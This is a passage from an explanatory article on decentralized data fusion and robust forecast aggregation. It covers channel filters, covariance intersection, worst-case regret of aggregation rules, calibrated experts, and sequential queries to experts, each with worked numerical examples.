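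One solution is to label the data. In the opening example, A could report "batch 1: five heads in five flips" and "batch 2: one head in five flips," while B reports batches 1 and 3. The principal counts each batch once and gets seven heads in 15 flips. The agents only need to label groups of flips that are always reported together, not individual flips. But they have to keep the labels whenever they pass data on, so reports no longer have a fixed size. Ahmed calls this tracking cumbersome and computationally demanding in general networks.

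Another solution is to record the data that each pair of neighboring agents has already shared. *Exact and Approximate Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021) describes the channel filter, which keeps this record as a separate posterior. An agent subtracts the record from a neighbor's new report before adding the rest.

In the line of three, A and B know each other's data after one exchange, and B also knows C's. In the next exchange, A takes B's total, subtracts the record of A's and B's data, and is left with C's data. B does the same with A's report and finds nothing new. Everyone's estimate is now 2 and stays there.

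The method fails if A and C are also linked directly. A then gets C's data from C in the first exchange. In the second, B's report contains C's data too, but the record for A and B doesn't, so A adds that data again. The channel filter is therefore exact only in networks without loops. The paper's other conditions are that agents send a message at every step without delay, and that the model is linear with normal noise. A network without loops is also fragile, since losing any one link splits it in two.

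### Averaging when nobody knows the overlap

If nobody has kept track, the principal can take a weighted average of the hyperparameters instead of adding updates:

ν = ων_A + (1 − ω)ν_B and n = ωn_A + (1 − ω)n_B,

with ω between 0 and 1. This is the geometric pooling described in the previous section. Ahmed shows why it never counts shared evidence twice. Each posterior is the product of a shared part and a private part. The shared part gets a power of ω from one agent and 1 − ω from the other, which add up to one, so it counts exactly once. A's private evidence gets only a weight of ω, and B's only 1 − ω.

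The resulting n can't be too high, because a weighted average of two counts never exceeds the larger one, and the combined data contain at least that many observations.

The forecast can still be badly wrong. In the opening example, every choice of ω gives Beta(7, 5), because the two reports are identical. The implied count of 10 flips is safely below the true 15, but the forecast is 0.58, almost as far from the correct 0.47 as when the updates were added. This is because the five shared heads count in full, while the private flips, which are mostly tails, count for half. The method also discards much of the evidence in large groups whose members have separate evidence. For the fifty people who each saw one head, it would count only one head in total.

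For normal distributions, this method is called covariance intersection, which *Distributed multi-object tracking over sensor networks* (2015) traces to a 1997 paper. It is meant to keep the stated variance conservative. *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) defines a conservative variance as an upper bound on the true variance for every correlation the agents consider possible.

Suppose two temperature estimates each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is (1 + r)/2, which is 0.5 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Covariance intersection assigns the average a variance of 1, which is never below the true variance.

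When there is only one unknown quantity, choosing ω to minimize the stated variance selects the more precise report and ignores the other. The method is more useful when agents know about different things. Suppose A has a precision of 10 for one cold store and 1 for another, while B has the reverse. Equal weights give a precision of 5.5 for both stores. If the reports were independent, the combined precision would be 11 for both, but each agent alone has a precision of only 1 for one of the stores.

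Other ways of choosing ω also have drawbacks. A popular rule makes the result equally distant from both agents' distributions. Ahmed points out that if B switched off its sensors while A collected a lot of data, this rule could discard much of what A learned.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends exchanging only new information where possible, using covariance intersection when that isn't enough, and always comparing actual errors with the stated variances. If the principal treated the two temperature estimates as independent when r was 0.5, she would state a variance of 0.5 for an average whose true variance was 0.75. Over many measurements, the squared errors would average about 1.5 times the variance she stated, so she could tell that something was wrong but not what had caused it.

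### Choosing the rule with the best worst case

Robust forecast aggregation asks which rule does best in the worst case, over every way the experts' evidence might be related. In the study described in the first section, Chen and colleagues compare the principal with an ideal forecaster who knows the whole model. The principal's regret is the average squared gap between their two forecasts, and the best guarantee depends heavily on what she can assume:

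| Assumption about the two experts | Regret of the best rule found | No rule can beat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One has all the other's information | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Independent evidence about whether the event happens | 0.0226 | 0.0225 |
| Independent evidence about a condition that affects the event's probability | 0.0255 | 0.0234 |

A regret of 0.0255 corresponds to a typical gap of 16 percentage points. With independent evidence, a simple average of the two forecasts has a worst-case regret of 0.0625, or a typical gap of 25 points.

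For the last row of the table, Chen and colleagues multiply the two experts' odds and raise the product to the power 0.585. A power of 1 would count the prior twice, and a power of 0.5 would give the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose the prior is 0.8 and both experts say 8/9, or odds of eight to one. Multiplying their odds gives 64 to one, a probability of 0.985. Dividing by the prior odds of four to one gives 16 to one, or 0.941, which is correct if their evidence is independent. If both experts had seen the same evidence, the correct answer would be 0.889. The rule gives 0.919 without using the prior.

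A power of 0.517 achieves the 0.0226 in the third row. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) had already presented a method that reaches almost the same figure, but the method computes the rule numerically instead of giving a formula.

When one expert has all the other's information, the correct forecast is the better-informed expert's, but the principal may not know which expert that is. The best rule then gives more weight to forecasts near 0 or 1. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.8, it returns 0.68. If she knows how each expert's forecasts are distributed, she can identify the better-informed one and reduce the regret to zero.

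More experts don't necessarily help. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) proves that with n experts whose evidence is independent and equally good, every rule has a worst-case regret of at least 1/4 − 3√(log n / n). As n grows, this bound approaches 1/4, the regret from always answering one half, because the ideal forecaster becomes almost certain while the principal, who doesn't know the prior, may still not know which way the evidence points. The bound is positive only above about a thousand experts, so it is uninformative for small panels.

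A long record of forecasts can reveal some of the missing structure. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, assume only that each expert is calibrated, so that it rains on a third of the days when an expert says 1/3. In their example, two experts forecast rain over three equal periods:

| | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
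| Expert 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Actual frequency of rain | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Calibration alone determines the last row. Expert 2's forecast of 2/3 for the first period must be right, and so must Expert 1's forecast of 2/3 for the third. Each expert forecast 1/3 for the other two periods, so the frequencies of rain in those periods must average 1/3. One of those frequencies is 2/3, so the frequency in the second period must be zero, whereas any average of the two forecasts for that period would be 1/3.

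Calibration usually leaves several possibilities open. Guo and colleagues then use a linear program to find the decisions with the best guaranteed payoff across all of them. With perfectly calibrated experts, this guarantee is at least as good as following the best single expert. The principal can learn to achieve it without ever seeing whether it rained, if the combinations of forecasts come from a fixed distribution.

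### Asking experts what they would add

The principal can also ask the experts about the overlap. In *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, Frongillo and colleagues consider a quantity that is the sum of independent signals, each with mean zero. Any group of experts may share a signal, and each expert's forecast is the sum of the signals they have seen. The principal should add the forecasts if the experts share no signals, and average the forecasts if the experts share every signal.

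If someone hears only the forecasts of n experts and combines them linearly, the best compromise is to multiply the sum of the forecasts by 2/(n + 1). In the worst case, this leaves ((n − 1)/(n + 1))² of the quantity's variance unexplained, which is 11% with two experts, 67% with ten and 96% with a hundred.

Asking one expert an extra question can let a principal combine forecasts without error. Suppose each expert sees one private signal and one that everybody sees. If the principal asks the first expert to predict the second expert's forecast, the answer is exactly the common signal, because the first expert expects the second's private signal to be zero. The principal can then subtract the common signal from each forecast to find the private signals, and add them to the common signal.

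For more complicated overlaps, she can question the experts in order, asking each what they would add to the earlier answers. The answers then add up to the exact total, so one question per expert is enough. She can pay each expert with the quadratic rule, scoring the answer against the part of the outcome that the earlier answers didn't account for. In the coin example, A would similarly report (7, 12) and B would add only the one head in five flips that A hadn't seen, which gives the correct (8, 17).

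This moves the difficulty from the principal to the experts, who have to know how their information overlaps. Later experts also have to reason about everyone who answered before them. If the principal can ask only d questions, the best she can guarantee is that a share of at most 1 − d/n of the variance stays unexplained, so with ten experts each question reduces this limit by another tenth of the variance.
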